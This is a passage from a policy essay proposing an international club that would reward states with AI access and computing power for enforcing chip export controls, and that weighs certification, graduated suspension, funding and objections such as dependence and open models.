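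They take aviation as their precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. The UN agency doesn't need enforcement powers of its own, because no airline wants to lose the American market.

Trager and colleagues add that a state might have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Countries are normally tempted to keep trading and leave enforcement to others, but under this rule a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk being excluded too.

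The comparison with aviation has limits. An official can see which airline has landed, but can't easily tell whether somebody used an uncertified model to design a car part. And while certified states could plausibly refuse AI products from a small country, they would find it very expensive to refuse a large share of Chinese goods, and they are unlikely to withdraw the United States' certificate.

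Certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea use a measurable threshold. These findings are encouraging for a certifier that asks whether a regulator can stop a dangerous release, but one that expects every country to copy the same law would have to fail most of them.

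For poorer countries, the most useful part of the proposal may be that the international organisation could monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do so. In the incentive model, this would lower c for the countries least able to bear it.

Dennis and colleagues compare options rather than propose one institution. They conclude that governments could start now with digital infrastructure and narrow applications, such as tools for farming or health care, while negotiating riskier transfers in a forum that includes poorer countries. That order is sensible, but narrow applications would give a club little to withdraw. The later *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines the redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and controls on dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient states need in place before they can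 take part.

### A stepwise design

A club could borrow from all of these proposals. Suppose a port state with a small technology industry has no controls on AI chips, and smugglers have started using its warehouses.

The club would provide some benefits before the port state had passed any law. These could include model access for universities, training places and a few public-service applications. If the government later lost interest, the club would have given up little. Early delivery matters because recipients have reason to doubt promises from rich countries. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

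For larger benefits, the club would publish criteria and the reward for meeting each one, so that a finance minister could compare the reward with the cost, as under the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The port state might receive a fixed amount of remote computing when it gave customs officers the power to hold undeclared AI servers. It could earn more once its licensing office was deciding real applications and its data centre operators were checking their customers. Chips for a monitored local data centre would come last, because the club could not easily recover them.

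The criteria should test performance as well as legislation, for example through exercises with fictitious buyers. The same terms would have to apply to a country with nothing to invest in the United States.

The port state would also need a voice in the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while only seven countries took part in all. Trager and colleagues suggest that the board of their organisation include states with and without advanced AI industries. They also warn that powerful states may stay away unless they have extra influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats.

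A club could give recipients half the votes on criteria, benefits and review procedures, while each supplier kept the final decision on its own exports. Recipients would see proposed changes to the control list before they were final, and suppliers would have to answer their comments in writing. Recipients would still have no veto over the list, but they would have more say than adherents to the Australia Group, who have no vote. After several good reviews, a recipient could become a full participant, provided no single government could block its admission.

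Independent reviewers would then check whether the port state was meeting the criteria. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a useful model because, according to Trager and colleagues, its evaluations cover whether authorities carry out their rules effectively. The club's reviewers should work for a permanent secretariat and publish their findings. The port state should have a hearing before any penalty, since reviewers would need to find out whether its officials had helped the smugglers or been fooled by them. The reviewers should also report on the suppliers, including whether they had delivered the promised computing power on time.

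If the reviewers found that a warehouse company had sent servers to China, the club would suspend that company first. If the country's government did nothing, the club would stop new chip shipments to the country and then reduce remote computing for its businesses. Hospitals and students would lose access last, as Iran kept its medical projects when the IAEA suspended others in 2007. Publishing the conditions for restoring access would give the government a reason to fix the problem.

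However, the first step of a graduated suspension may be too small to work on its own. In the large programme, removing only a quarter of the $200 million would produce an expected loss of $45 million, less than the $60 million needed. The port state would have to believe that further steps would follow quickly. A threat to cut off everything at once would look stronger, but suppliers might never carry it out.

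Suppliers would have to secure funding before any of this began. A government has three years of access to lose only if it expects to receive them, so an annual budget weakens the incentive even when the programme is generous. O'Keefe warns that arms-control bodies have persistently struggled for money. Suppliers could pay five years of contributions into a fund in advance, which would also stop any one of them from withdrawing support over an unrelated quarrel. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors share the cost of computing for institutions in poorer countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a collaborative that would pool members' money to acquire or develop AI systems for people the market serves badly. Such a body could buy access from several companies so that recipients did not depend on one.

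### Objections to the bargain

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways that sharing AI could spread dangerous capabilities. More people could misuse advanced models, for example to help design biological weapons, and additional developers could increase the pressure on everyone to release products before testing them properly. A club could restrict the most sensitive help, as nuclear suppliers did with enrichment, by providing enough computing capacity to run existing models but not enough to train the most advanced ones.

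This line is harder to draw for AI because the same chips can train a model or run one, whereas an enrichment plant looks different from a hospital's radiotherapy machine. Limits on the number of chips and checks on workloads would help, and a provider that keeps a model on its own computers can maintain the safeguards. For the most dangerous models, the club might have to refuse access altogether and accept the resentment this causes.

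Dependence is the hardest objection for this design to avoid. Recipients may build public services on foreign systems, and a supplier may then threaten to cut them off over an unrelated issue. Dennis and colleagues also warn that suppliers could restrict technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. A Malaysian official might see the November 2026 licensing rule this way if Washington later offered to relax it as a reward. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a similar concern that hardware monitoring could leave the Global South with systems it "can use but cannot govern".

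Suppliers sometimes prefer this outcome. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". A recipient could reasonably ask whether the club was meeting its needs or discouraging it from building its own capacity. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that US-Chinese rivalry significantly influences how AI's benefits spread.

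Dependence may still be better than going without frontier AI. Few middle powers could build their own frontier systems soon, and Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues for importing them. The club can limit the harm by agreeing to suspend access only for diversion, never over a UN vote or a trade dispute. It could also adopt the safeguards in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, which include open standards and work that users can move to another provider. But these make it easier to leave, which reduces the club's leverage. Any access the club can withdraw creates some dependence, and a government would have to decide whether the benefits justified it.

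A club might also reward states for being risky. In the incentive model, a country that gains more from smuggling needs a larger benefit, V, to change its behaviour. If the club set benefits on that basis alone, it would give the most to the ports with the worst smuggling and nothing to a landlocked country with honest officials and no chip trade. Governments might let smuggling grow before applying for help.

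Published criteria address part of this problem. The club should reward countries for the standard they reach rather than for how much they improve, because rewarding improvement favours those that started worst. Countries with no smuggling problem should also be able to get basic model access and training. But the same terms for everyone would probably be too weak an incentive for the largest transhipment hubs, where g is highest, so suppliers would still need to apply other pressure there, such as closer scrutiny of exports.

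Finally, better open models could make club access less attractive. Dennis and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the best open models were already relatively close to the best closed ones. A year later, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) described the performance gap as closing rapidly. A suspended state could still use open models, so it would lose only the difference in value. If a ministry values the best closed model at $10 million a year and the best open one at $8 million, it would lose $2 million a year. If the open model improves until it is worth $9.5 million, the loss falls to $500,000.

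Computing power should hold its value better than access to particular models, since users still need chips to run a free model, and a more capable model gives them more reason to want chips. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would reduce this demand for some tasks. A club would therefore do better to build its offer around computing power, though this would be an advantage only while chips remained scarce. If Chinese companies could export enough chips to run good open models, a suspended state could replace most of what it had lost, as in the case where a rival supplies $150 million of the $200 million.
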